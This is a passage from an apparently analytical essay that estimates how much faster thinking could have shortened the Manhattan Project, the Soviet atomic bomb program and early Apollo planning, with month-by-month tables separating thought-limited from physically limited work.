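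The physicist Edward Teller thought this was a disastrous mistake. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford recalled Teller telling him that the decision wasted more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. Benford added that another six months of work would have solved the engineering problems "without question" and produced a bomb in the spring of 1944. He was promoting a novel built on this premise. Its hero is his father-in-law, Karl Cohen, who did the wartime calculations for the centrifuge. Teller's remark is a recollection over lunch, reported decades later.

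The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* gives the reasons for the decision. By the autumn of 1942, the full-scale machine built by Westinghouse shook violently at certain speeds. Its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing, and nobody could make a seal that was both gas-tight and corrosion-proof. Beams's experimental machine achieved only 60% of the separation predicted by theory.

The same account contains enough figures to test Benford's date. Urey estimated that 6,000 centrifuges could produce 100 grams of highly enriched uranium a day. Westinghouse offered 1,000 machines a month, starting six months after an order. If Groves had placed the order in November 1942, the plant would have been complete in November 1943. If every machine had worked as theory predicted and output had risen in step with the number of machines, the plant would have accumulated 70 kg by about July 1945, almost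 exactly when Oak Ridge did. Given the performance Beams was actually getting, planners thought they might need 25,000 machines for the same output. In that case, the uranium would not have been ready until the spring of 1946.

Benford's six extra months of development would have moved the order to May 1943. For the project to have enough uranium for a bomb by the spring of 1944, Westinghouse would then have had to build machines about eight times as fast as it had offered, and every machine would have had to work perfectly. The project might have bought extra factories with the money it spent on K-25, but those would also have taken time to build.

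Some accounts make the decision sound more final than it was. Gosling writes that the committee canceled the centrifuge in November 1942, while the Department of Energy describes limited support that lasted until January 1944. Reed uses Army records in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* to show that by then engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and pilot machines were enriching uranium almost as well as theory predicted. This supports Teller on one point, since more money might have produced a working machine by the middle of 1943. But the project would then have had to manufacture thousands of them, so a gain of a few months looks more plausible than a year.

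R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who has studied Beams's wartime papers, makes a better case for the centrifuge. In *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), he writes that the United States led the world in centrifuge design and then abandoned the technology while it was still immature. Kemp's later work is also the basis for Ord's view that the wartime teams settled too early on a basic design. If Ord is right, six more months of adjusting that design might have achieved little, but a simpler machine could have changed the schedule entirely.

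The simpler machine came from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who worked on centrifuges in Soviet captivity after the war. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, cites two progress reports on the design, one that Zippe wrote at the University of Virginia in 1959 and another that he wrote with Beams. Faster thinkers with time to spare might have found Zippe's design during the war. That would have meant choosing a better way to enrich uranium, however, and nothing in the wartime record shows how much thinking it would have taken.

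### How much time could faster thinking have saved?

The count runs from September 1942 to the bombing of Hiroshima in early August 1945 and follows Y-12, through which all the uranium for the bomb passed. It omits the gun because the gun had slack. The ranges are rough estimates, made the same way as those for 1939–1942.

| Stretch | Months | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
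| Choosing the methods, September to December 1942 | 4 | 0–1 | 3–4 | 0 |
| Designing Y-12, January to March 1943 | 3 | 1–3 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Building and equipping Y-12, April to October 1943 | 7 | 0–2 | 0 | 5–7 |
| Failures and repairs, November 1943 to April 1944 | 6 | 0–2 | 0 | 4–6 |
| Raising output and adding feed plants, May 1944 to early August 1945 | 15 | 0–4 | 0 | 11–15 |
| Total | 35 | 1–12 | 3–4 | 20–30 |

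The early months of 1943 are classed as mixed because builders had started work while Lawrence's staff were still designing. The two months in the third row allow for late blueprints. In the last row, up to four months cover the K-25 barrier and the redesign work at Y-12. K-25's first section waited nine months for its barriers, but manufacturing and testing took much of that time. An earlier barrier would have raised Y-12's output, but Y-12 would still have been needed.

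Thinking ten times faster would have saved between 0.9 and 10.8 months, or 3% to 31% of the schedule. The saving would probably have been in the lower half of that range, because the engineers spent most of the mixed months running machines, waiting for parts and making barrier samples. The uranium bomb did not have to wait for the plutonium bomb, since either type would have given the United States a weapon. The first plutonium device exploded in a test three weeks before Hiroshima, so saving more than three weeks on the uranium bomb would have brought the first atomic explosion forward.

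## The plutonium bomb, 1943–1945: a design problem that production revealed

While the Oak Ridge plants were enriching uranium, the Manhattan Project was preparing to make plutonium in reactors at Hanford. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can extract it from used reactor fuel without separating isotopes. The project had planned to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, but measurements ruled that out two months before the first Hanford reactor started.

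### Building Hanford

Compton's laboratory in Chicago began designing production reactors in June 1942. By October it still had not chosen between cooling by helium, water or liquid metal. Groves gave the scientists a week to decide and, according to Gosling, told them that even a wrong decision was better than none. Compton had good reason to hesitate, because a cooling system absorbs neutrons and nobody knew how many a lattice of uranium and graphite could lose and still sustain a chain reaction. In December, Fermi's reactor showed that the margin was larger than anyone had expected, which made water cooling feasible. In late February 1943, DuPont dropped its own helium design for Chicago's water-cooled one.

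By then Groves had approved the site, on 16 January according to the National Park Service, and the Army had started to acquire about half a million acres. Many owners went to court over the price, and the Army settled with them because it valued time over money. Builders broke ground for the first reactor's cooling plant on 27 August and started on the reactor in February 1944. Popp and colleagues report that so many workers left that DuPont hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work.

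Design held up part of the work. In the summer of 1943, DuPont stopped building the chemical plants that would extract the plutonium, partly because it lacked final blueprints. It was also short of workers, so faster drafting would not have helped much. Problems with the fuel lasted longer. Each piece of uranium needed an airtight aluminum can, but many of the early cans had faulty welds, and in mid-1944 Hanford still did not have enough good ones.

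The first reactor, B Reactor, started up on 26 September 1944. Early the next morning it was running at a higher power than any reactor before it. After about three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped. The next morning the reactor started again, and its power climbed to the same level and fell once more.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium splits and that absorbs neutrons very readily. When enough xenon had built up, the chain reaction stopped, and it could restart once the xenon decayed. DuPont's engineers had given the reactor many more fuel tubes than it seemed to need, over the objections of scientists who thought this too cautious. Filling the spare tubes with uranium supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Without those tubes, DuPont would probably have had to rebuild the reactor.

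The first irradiated fuel came out on 25 December, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945, the month B Reactor reached full production power. The xenon therefore delayed production by less than three months, since the fuel needed some of that time in the reactor anyway. The spare tubes, which DuPont had ordered before anyone knew of the problem, probably saved far more time than quicker thinkers might have saved by finding the cause a little sooner.

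### Why reactor-made plutonium ruled out the gun

If plutonium-239 stays in the reactor that made it, some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Nuclei of plutonium-240 often split spontaneously and release neutrons. With plutonium-240 present, a stray neutron would almost certainly start the chain reaction in the short time a gun takes to bring its two pieces together, and the metal would blow itself apart before much of it had split. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240 because it is the same element, so removal would have taken an isotope-separation plant like those at Oak Ridge.

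Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium, had warned of this. But nobody knew how much plutonium-240 a reactor would make or how often it would split. Physicists could not calculate either number from theory. The specks of plutonium made in cyclotrons had been exposed to too few neutrons to contain much plutonium-240, so physicists needed plutonium from a working reactor.

The plutonium came from X-10, a pilot reactor that DuPont built at Oak Ridge between February and October 1943. The first few milligrams reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and the first gram in February, as the chemist Edward Hammel (2000) recalls in *The Taming of “49”*. In the spring, the physicist Emilio Segrè found signs that the plutonium was releasing too many neutrons. He confirmed the result in July, and within days Oppenheimer ended work on the plutonium gun.

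The Manhattan Project thus had to start producing plutonium before it could learn what kind of bomb to design. Fortunately, it had a pilot reactor. Groves had skipped the pilot plants for uranium to save time. If he had also skipped the pilot reactor for plutonium, Los Alamos would have had no reactor-made samples until February 1945, and would have learned at least six months later than it did that the gun design would not work with plutonium.

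Metallurgists had a similar experience. While they waited for plutonium, they practiced on uranium and other substitutes, but Hammel says this work was neither relevant nor very helpful. Their first plutonium samples had very different densities. By June 1944 they had established that the metal's internal structure changes several times as it warms. They had so little plutonium that they recycled each specimen as soon as they had measured it.

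Los Alamos could have put more effort into implosion earlier, as a hedge against the gun failing. Implosion sets off a plutonium bomb by compressing the metal with explosives. Seth Neddermeyer had been running small implosion experiments since 1943, but the head of the ordnance division gave them low priority. That autumn the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that a faster implosion would need less plutonium than a gun and could use plutonium that was less pure. The laboratory's leaders were taking the idea seriously by early 1944, months before Segrè's result. They might have moved people to implosion sooner if they had paid more attention to Seaborg's warning, but they chose to work on the method that looked easier.

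### Calculating an implosion

In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around implosion. He created one division to study the physics of the bomb and another to develop its explosives, and Conant sent him scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge along with every machinist he could hire. The planners had expected a staff of about 300, but by the end of the war about 7,000 people lived and worked at Los Alamos.

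Theorists had to predict how a shock wave would travel through several materials, which meant solving equations with no exact solution. People with desk calculators, many of them wives of the scientific staff, did the first calculations. They split each problem into small steps and passed their results from one person to the next. The group eventually had 25 members and was the largest in the theoretical division.

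The laboratory had also ordered punched-card accounting machines from IBM to calculate critical masses for the gun. Priorities had begun to change by the time the machines arrived on 4 April 1944, and within about a week the laboratory was using them on an implosion problem. The physicist Richard Feynman raced the machines against the desk-calculator group, which kept up for two days and then tired. Lewis writes that the first implosion problem took the machines three months.

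The machines finished eight implosion problems in 1944 and 17 in 1945. These calculations strongly influenced the design. They suggested that the version the laboratory had favored until late 1944 might not compress evenly enough to work. In September of that year, the physicist Robert Christy proposed a more conservative version, and further calculations indicated that it would produce a powerful explosion.

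The fastest computing came too late to influence that choice. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that the machines had been completing less than one problem a month, and none in March 1945. Feynman then got permission to tell the soldiers who ran them what the calculations were for. The soldiers found ways to run up to three problems at once, using cards of different colors, and finished twelve between April and July. The time per problem fell from about three months to three weeks. Idle machines and secrecy had caused much of the earlier delay, and secrecy had also slowed the physicists in 1940.

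More computing machines did not always help. In May 1945 IBM opened a second computing laboratory, at Columbia University, to calculate the radiation from the bomb. The laboratory completed two steps of the calculation a day and mailed the results to Los Alamos, which eventually stopped the work because theorists could solve the equations faster analytically.

The calculations also depended on measurements. When Los Alamos opened, many of the nuclear constants it needed were uncertain by more than 25% to 50%. Physicists took apart four university accelerators, reassembled them on the site and measured the constants again. Chadwick finds that by 1945 they had reduced many of the uncertainties to less than 5% or 10%. Estimates of the critical mass varied widely during this work, and the mood of the laboratory changed with them.

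### Casting, firing and measuring

Between late 1944 and the spring of 1945, Los Alamos ran hundreds of implosion experiments. Its staff cast blocks of explosive, fired them, measured the results and tried again. They also had to develop detonators that would all go off at the same moment. Thinking faster between trials would have saved some time, but each trial would still have needed new castings.

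The laboratory approved the implosion design at the end of February 1945 by Hammel's account, or in March by Gosling's. Few of its scientists were willing to use the bomb without testing it first. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, later explained that the step from experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous, and that if a bomb dropped on Japan failed to explode, the enemy might recover the plutonium.

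According to Carr, crews started building roads, bunkers and towers in the New Mexico desert in the fall of 1944 for the test, which Oppenheimer named Trinity. The following spring, one contractor's 200 men worked 30 days at a stretch. On 7 May the scientists rehearsed by blowing up 100 tons of TNT. A stray electrical signal set it off a quarter of a second early, and they lost some of their data.

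In July, Los Alamos ran short of usable explosive castings. It needed two sets, one for the Trinity test and one for a trial without plutonium, but many of the castings had air pockets. George Kistiakowsky, who headed the explosives division, spent most of a night drilling into faulty castings with a dental drill and filling the holes with molten explosive. The trial took place on 14 July, and its first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak.

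Two days later, on 16 July 1945, the plutonium device exploded with a force of about 18,600 tons of TNT. That spring the theorists had hoped for around 5,000. Their calculations had been good enough to choose a design that worked, but had underestimated its yield by almost a factor of four.

### How far could an instant design have moved the test?

Wellerstein (2025) reconstructed the deliveries of bomb material from partly declassified graphs in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*. By 18 April 1945, Los Alamos had received about a tenth of the plutonium it needed for one bomb. Hanford's output then rose steeply, and by about 30 May the laboratory had enough. Oak Ridge had shipped enough uranium for the gun-type bomb by about 17 July.

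The implosion design was therefore ready on paper three months before the plutonium arrived, compared with five months for the uranium gun. Those three months were not all slack, because the bomb still had to be built after the design was approved. The metallurgists completed the plutonium parts on 1 July, but the explosives were not ready until about 12 July, so the explosives caused the final delay.

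If Los Alamos had had a finished implosion design from the start, with the explosives already cast and tested, the Trinity test could have taken place 11 to 22 days earlier. The laboratory would still have had to wait for enough plutonium until about 30 May, 47 days before Trinity. Its metallurgists would then have had to purify and shape the plutonium. They had made a set of test pieces that spring in about three weeks, and the real parts took them about a month from the date enough plutonium had arrived. Adding four days to assemble the device at the test site puts the earliest test between 24 June and 5 July.

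A ready implosion design might have saved more time if the laboratory had used it with uranium. Groves's August 1944 timetable for the Army also included implosion bombs, made with uranium or plutonium, in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. Implosion needs less material than a gun, so Oak Ridge could have supplied such a bomb sooner. On that timetable, the first explosion might have come up to three and a half months before Trinity. His forecast was hopeful, though, and the project never tested whether Oak Ridge could have met it.

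The designers finished so close to the plutonium's arrival because their deadline depended on it. Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of Los Alamos, writes that the laboratory had to have a bomb ready for production by the time usable amounts of material arrived. Groves's biographer told the Nuclear Museum that from early 1945 Groves could see roughly when he would have enough plutonium for a test. If Hanford had been running earlier, the laboratory would have had an earlier deadline and perhaps more staff. It might then have settled for a cruder design or missed the deadline, since the implosion design, unlike the gun design, had little time to spare.

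### What a much faster computer would have changed

ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was not finished until the end of 1945. It could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours, making it 2,400 times as fast. If Los Alamos had received a machine in April 1944 that was just 24 times as fast as its accounting machines, a hundredth of ENIAC's speedup over a person, it could have finished the year's eight implosion problems in under two weeks of running time instead of about nine months.

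Theorists might then have seen the early design's weakness by the summer and checked Christy's alternative within weeks after he proposed it. If the experiments had kept pace, they could have settled the design in the autumn of 1944, about four months early. The explosives staff would have had those months to make better castings, and the July shortage might not have happened. But the plutonium would have arrived on the same day, so the test would have moved up by the same 11 to 22 days.

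Segrè's measurement made the implosion calculations urgent, and a faster computer could not have replaced it. A faster computer would have been more useful if the laboratory had trusted the computer's results enough to skip the Trinity test, but the error in the predicted force of the explosion suggests that the scientists were right to be cautious.

### The tally for the whole Manhattan Project

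The count below covers the implosion bomb from September 1942 to the Trinity test, because its explosives were the last part to be ready. It then adds the earlier period, starting with the discovery of fission. The ranges are rough estimates, made as in the earlier tables.

| Stretch | Months | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and planning reactors, September 1942 to January 1943 | 5 | 1–4 | 0–2 | 1–4 |
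| Building the X-10 pilot reactor, February to October 1943 | 9 | 0–1 | 0 | 8–9 |
| Making and measuring reactor plutonium, November 1943 to mid-July 1944 | 8.5 | 0–1 | 0 | 7.5–8.5 |
| Finding an implosion design, mid-July 1944 to February 1945 | 7.5 | 1–5 | 0 | 2.5–6.5 |
| Making and testing the device, March to mid-July 1945 | 4.5 | 0–1 | 0 | 3.5–4.5 |
| September 1942 to Trinity | 34.5 | 2–12 | 0–2 | 22.5–32.5 |
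| January 1939 to August 1942 | 43 | 2–18 | 9–23 | 16–22 |
| Whole effort | 77.5 | 4–30 | 9–25 | 38.5–54.5 |

After 1942, the search for an implosion design has the widest range. Christy's proposal was approved about five months later, and calculations and firing trials went on in parallel between the proposal and its approval.

On this path alone, thinking ten times faster after September 1942 would have saved 1.8 to 10.8 months. But a plutonium bomb also needed Hanford, so it could have been ready that much sooner only if Hanford had been too. The project spent the twelve months to August 1943 choosing a reactor, finding a site, buying land and drawing plans before it broke ground for B Reactor. If 2 to 10 of those months were limited by thinking speed, Hanford would have been ready 1.8 to 9 months sooner, and the plutonium bomb at most that much sooner.

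Either kind of bomb would have been enough, so the date of the first atomic explosion depends on which was ready first. If thinking had been ten times faster, the uranium bomb would have been ready between a few days and 10.1 months before Trinity's actual date. If we take the earlier bomb at each end of the range, the first explosion would have come 1.8 to 10.1 months sooner, a cut of 5% to 29%.

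If the count starts at the discovery of fission, the saving rises to between 3.6 and 26.3 months out of 77.5, or 5% to 34%. More than half of the upper figure comes from the period before August 1942, and much of that comes from the ten doubtful months before the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Without those months, the upper figure falls to about 17 months, or 22%.

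## The Soviet bomb, 1945–1949: building with a design already in hand

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. By the second half of 1945, spies had given its scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet leaders wanted a copy. The program was the nearest thing to an experiment that removes design time and changes little else. The copy took 48 months from the order that started the crash program, longer than the 34.5 months the Americans had needed from September 1942 to the Trinity test, which suggests that design was not the main obstacle.

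### What the spies supplied

Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that Britain was planning a bomb, but Stalin suspected a trick to draw resources away from the war. In February 1943 his government set up a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that Kurchatov's laboratory still had only 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of a book by the historian David Holloway, adds that Stalin's security chief, Lavrentii Beria, also suspected disinformation. Nearly four years passed between the first report and a full commitment, partly because of the German invasion. Faster work by the physicists could have done little to shorten the rest of the delay, because their superiors did not believe the intelligence reports already available.

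The bombing of Hiroshima convinced the Soviet leadership to start a crash program. On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed an order that put a committee under Beria in charge of it, and he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

The best information on the bomb came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, independently supplied material that helped confirm it. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, acknowledged in 1992 that it was "a replica of the American". Shamberg writes that Stalin and his aides did not trust their own scientists to produce an original design. The scientists also had good reason to prefer a proven design. Veterans of the project recalled that Beria had a list of the punishments they would receive if the test failed.

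### Waiting for uranium

Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for one that would produce plutonium. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, he started with 700 grams of powder left over from before the war. At the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people. Donkeys carried the ore out of the mountains of Central Asia, at most 100 kilograms at a time, and producing a tonne of concentrate took about 2,000 tonnes of ore.

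In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. A factory near Moscow used them to make uranium metal for the experimental reactor, F-1. Between June and November 1946 the factory solved the problems of producing the metal. F-1 started on 25 December 1946 with 45 tonnes of uranium and about 400 tonnes of graphite. Kurchatov had been working toward a graphite reactor since 1943, and the graphite factory had developed its process by August 1945, so the start date depended on the uranium supply.

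Ord cites Kurchatov's estimate that the German uranium brought the first plutonium-producing reactor forward by about a year. A rough check against Shamberg's production figures makes this plausible, if perhaps a little high. F-1 and the production reactor together needed about 195 tonnes, more than the German stock could supply. Mines in Eastern Europe supplied ore containing about 60 tonnes of uranium in 1946 and 209 in 1947, and Central Asia produced another 66 in 1947. Without the German stock, F-1 would probably have had to wait until well into 1947. By the end of that year there would have been enough ore for both reactors, though turning it into pure metal would have taken longer. Experiments on F-1 also helped to settle the dimensions of the production reactor, so a delay to F-1 would probably have delayed the production reactor too.

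### A reactor unloaded by hand

Engineers started designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before F-1 ran. The production reactor was at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city in the Urals, where about 45,000 people, many of them prisoners, worked on the construction in 1947 and 1948. Construction began long before the country had enough uranium to fill the reactor. Engineers were still loading it in the spring of 1948, so it is hard to tell whether construction or the uranium supply determined when it reached full power, on 22 June.

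The reactor soon began to fail. Water ran through aluminum tubes to cool the uranium inside them, and the tubes corroded and leaked into the graphite. Soviet engineers had never tested aluminum for long under such heat and radiation, so they were in effect testing it during the reactor's first months of operation. They shut the reactor down on 20 January 1949.

Beria, Kurchatov and two other leaders of the project decided to save the reactor's uranium load. The reactor was designed to drop the uranium blocks into a water basin below, from which they would go on to plutonium extraction. But this would have damaged many blocks, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium for a second load. Workers, including thousands of prisoners, instead pulled 39,000 highly radioactive blocks out through the top of the reactor and sorted them by hand, which took 39 days. Kurchatov joined in and received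 a dangerous dose of radiation. Meanwhile, an aircraft factory prepared new tubes with a protective coating, and the reactor restarted at the end of March.

Faster thinkers might have asked for coated tubes from the start, but the uranium shortage made the failure much harder to repair. The leaders limited the delay to about two months by sacrificing the workers' health. Medvedev cites an official count of 2,089 workers who developed radiation sickness while the plant was setting up plutonium production. That count excludes the prisoners and soldiers who built the plant.

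Builders began work on the chemical plant for extracting plutonium in December 1946, and it delivered its first product in February 1949. Metallurgists made their first piece of plutonium metal, 8.7 grams, in April. They finished the parts for the bomb at the beginning of August, and the test followed within four weeks.

### A copy that took longer than the original

In June 1946 the government told the bomb laboratory at Sarov, about 400 km from Moscow, to have experimental bombs ready by 1 September 1947. In February 1948 the government conceded that the laboratory had missed its deadlines because of unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties, and set a new one of 1 March 1949. Shamberg reports that the designers had solved all their problems by January 1949.

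Soviet designers took more than three years to arrive at a design that Fuchs had described in 1945, while Los Alamos had needed about seven months after it reorganized around implosion. But the Soviet laboratories at Sarov did not start work until the spring of 1947, and the stolen papers did not explain how to detonate the charge. The designers also had to check everything because they could not be sure Fuchs's account was reliable. Secrecy added to the work, since only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew they were copying an American bomb. Everyone else received general instructions and had to justify each choice afresh. Espionage therefore removed much less of the design work than one might expect.

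Even so, the designers finished about six months before the plutonium parts were ready. They spent some of that time testing components, as their American counterparts had. They had missed their original deadline by 16 months, but this did not delay the test, because if they had met it, they would have waited almost two years for the plutonium.

The table compares the American and Soviet plutonium programs, counting months from September 1942 and from the order of 20 August 1945.

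| Step | American date | Month | Soviet date | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | 3 | December 1946 | 16 |
| First production reactor starts | September 1944 | 25 | June 1948 | 34 |
| First plutonium from it reaches the metallurgists | February 1945 | 29 | February 1949 | 42 |
| Test | July 1945 | 34.5 | August 1949 | 48 |

The Americans took about 31.5 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, and the Soviets took about 32. Nearly all of the difference between the two programs' total times arose before their first reactors ran, while the Soviets were looking for uranium. The Americans had already started collecting theirs before September 1942.

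A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books calls the Soviet result impressive for a country devastated by the war and with a much smaller industrial base than the United States. These differences are the main weakness of the comparison, because a ready design might have saved the Soviets many months that they then lost to shortages of machinery and skilled labor. The totals alone cannot rule that out. The dates of the separate branches are better evidence because they show that the design was finished well before the plutonium was ready.

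The Nth Country Experiment, which ran in the US from the spring of 1964 to April 1967, also suggests that designing a bomb takes little labor. A US weapons laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates to design one using only published sources. Three took part, and the National Security Archive (2025) puts their total effort at three person-years. Officials judged their design workable. The experiment's report named plutonium production as the major expense of such a weapon. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a nuclear-history blog, objects to headlines that credited the physicists with building a bomb, because a design on paper is trivial compared with making the material and assembling the device. Building Chelyabinsk-40 alone had taken 45,000 people.

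### How much time did espionage save?

Shamberg cites publications that put the saving from the American design at a year. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, estimates that Soviet espionage as a whole saved at least 12 to 18 months. According to Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book, the Soviets would probably have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without help from spies, which would mean a saving of at least 16 months and possibly three years. One to two years is a fair summary, although nobody can observe how the program would have gone without the spies.

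Without the stolen design, Soviet designers would probably have finished a bomb later than August 1949, but perhaps not by much. They began experiments on a design of their own in the spring of 1948, reported in 1949 that it was better than the American one, and tested it in 1951. It weighed about half as much as the copy of the American bomb and was twice as powerful. Khariton and his colleague Yurii Smirnov later wrote that making the copy had slowed this work, so without the copy the Soviet design might have been ready before 1951.

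Much of the other intelligence was not about the bomb's design. In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 stolen American reports. Fifty-five covered the chemistry of uranium, including how to make the pure metal, 29 covered graphite reactors, and only ten were about developing a bomb. Kurchatov wrote that intelligence allowed his scientists to skip many laborious stages of research. Those stages would have included both calculations and experiments, and without the intelligence, faster thinkers could have shortened only the calculations.

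Kurchatov also learned from the reports which routes worked. Unlike the Americans in 1942, he could concentrate on graphite reactors and plutonium, and by the autumn of 1945 he knew that a plutonium bomb had exploded. He chose better because he had this information, and thinking faster without it would not have had the same result.

Knowing which method to use did not always make the work quick. The Soviets chose gaseous diffusion as their main method of enrichment because of the published Smyth Report, and began building a plant in December 1945. When its first sections ran in 1948, machines broke down and the gas decomposed inside them. Beria gave the engineers three months to fix the plant and hinted at prison if they failed. The plant then enriched uranium to only 75% uranium-235, too little for the planned bomb, and a separate electromagnetic plant had to finish the enrichment. The Soviet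 Union did not test a bomb containing this uranium until 1951.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed that they, rather than the physicists, were the fathers of the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reject this claim in *The Khariton version*. The record of the factories supports them, since stolen papers could not supply uranium or keep a reactor running. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tonnes of captured material saved about a year, similar to the lower estimates of the time saved by all the espionage.

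If Kurchatov's staff had thought ten times faster after August 1945, with the same stolen papers, they might have finished the bomb up to about ten months sooner, a cut of roughly a fifth. This estimate assumes that only the speed of thinking limited progress for about six months in 1946, while chemists worked out how to produce uranium metal, and for about five months in 1949, while metallurgists learned to make the plutonium parts. But factory trials took up part of both periods, and in 1949 the metallurgists also depended on plutonium from a reactor that had been shut down until the end of March, so the real saving would have been much smaller. Spies could save more time than this because they brought the results of American experiments, which faster thinkers would still have had to carry out themselves.

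## Apollo, 1961–1966: choosing a way to the Moon and getting the engines to work

When Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, one American had been to space, for fifteen minutes, and NASA had not decided how to reach the Moon. The agency had already hired Rocketdyne, a California company, to build the engine for a very large rocket. Over the next five years, the choice of route, the engine and the rocket's second stage each seemed likely at some point to delay the landing.

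### Three ways to the Moon

In direct flight, a huge new rocket called Nova would send one spacecraft straight to the lunar surface. The whole craft would land, carrying all the fuel and the heat shield it needed to return to Earth.

In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two or more smaller Saturn rockets would launch a large spacecraft in parts, which would join up in orbit. The assembled spacecraft would then land on the Moon and return, as in direct flight.

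In lunar-orbit rendezvous, a single Saturn would send a main ship and a small lander into orbit around the Moon. The lander would take astronauts down to the surface and back up to the main ship, which would carry them home.

The argument for the third route was that it saved weight. Anything that lands on the Moon needs fuel to slow down and more fuel to lift off again, so less fuel is needed if the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home stay in lunar orbit. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) describes how William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, worked this out in early 1960. His fairly simple calculations suggested that it would save at least half the total weight. A Russian rocket theorist had set down the basic idea in 1916 and a British scientist in 1948, though Langley's engineers said they had not known of either.

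The objection to lunar orbit rendezvous was that it was risky. No two spacecraft had ever met in orbit. Astronauts could come home if a rendezvous failed near the Earth, but they would die if it failed near the Moon.

### Fourteen months of argument

John Houbolt, another Langley engineer, spent 1961 trying to get NASA to compare the three routes. A committee that was estimating the cost of a Moon landing when Kennedy spoke assumed direct flight. A second committee ranked lunar-orbit rendezvous a distant third, with no first-place votes. A third committee's instructions covered only Earth orbit, so its chairman would not let Houbolt discuss lunar-orbit rendezvous, and in August it recommended Earth-orbit rendezvous.

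A fourth committee finally asked for a comparison of all the routes. Langley contributed a two-volume report, which came out on 31 October. On 15 November Houbolt bypassed his superiors and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator. The letter reached Joseph Shea, an engineer who joined NASA in January 1962 and took over the study of which route to choose.

Engineers in the group designing the spacecraft had already begun to see that landing a large craft on the Moon would be very hard, and that a separate lander could be built for that one job. Wernher von Braun, whose center in Huntsville, Alabama, was developing the Saturn rockets, held out longest. *How do we go to the Moon?* notes that Earth-orbit rendezvous would have given his center more work. He gave way on 7 June 1962, after a meeting of more than six hours.

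NASA's leaders approved lunar-orbit rendezvous by the end of June and announced it on 11 July. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, the president's science advisers held up the announcement by demanding that NASA defend its choice. Shea's staff estimated that lunar-orbit rendezvous would cost $9.2 billion, against $10.6 billion for the other routes, and would allow a landing six to eight months sooner. They issued the final version of the comparison at the end of July, after the announcement.

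Thirteen and a half months passed between Kennedy's speech and the announcement. At least three of them, from August to October 1961, were spent on a comparison nobody had made before. Shea's studies took another five, bringing the total to eight, but he spent part of that time on persuasion, and his superior had also told him to use the task to bring the Huntsville and Houston centers together. The remaining five and a half to ten and a half months, depending on how much of Shea's work counts as study, were spent deciding.

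Evidence supports both ends of that range. Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, told Congress that in the autumn of 1961 nobody had studied the routes in enough depth to justify committing such large sums. But Seamans had long preferred lunar-orbit rendezvous and chose not to impose it on the centers. Faster thinkers might also have given Houbolt a hearing sooner, because the first American spaceflights left the spacecraft engineers little time to think about the Moon.

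NASA could have chosen Earth-orbit rendezvous in August 1961, more than ten months before it made its actual decision. But if Shea's estimate was right, that route would have taken six to eight months longer than the one NASA chose, so the landing would have come at most a few months sooner and cost more.

### What waited for the decision

Work on the lander, later called the lunar module, could not start until NASA decided how to reach the Moon. NASA approved its development on 10 July 1962 and chose Grumman to build it that November, almost a year after choosing North American Aviation to build the main ship. If NASA had reached agreement in October 1961, work on the lunar module would have started about nine months earlier.

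Meanwhile, NASA went ahead with the rocket before settling its design, the same concurrency as at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980) recounts a June 1961 meeting at which von Braun's staff briefed companies bidding to build a second stage but could not tell them how wide it would be. One official explained that NASA could have settled its doubts first, but would have lost six weeks. The planned diameter had just grown from 6.6 to 8.1 meters, and the finished stage measured 10 meters.

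### An engine that shook itself apart

Five F-1 engines would lift the Saturn V, the rocket NASA chose for the Moon landing. Each burned about three tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second and produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust. Its combustion chamber ran at 1,125 pounds per square inch. The highest pressure engineers had achieved before then was 520, according to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021).

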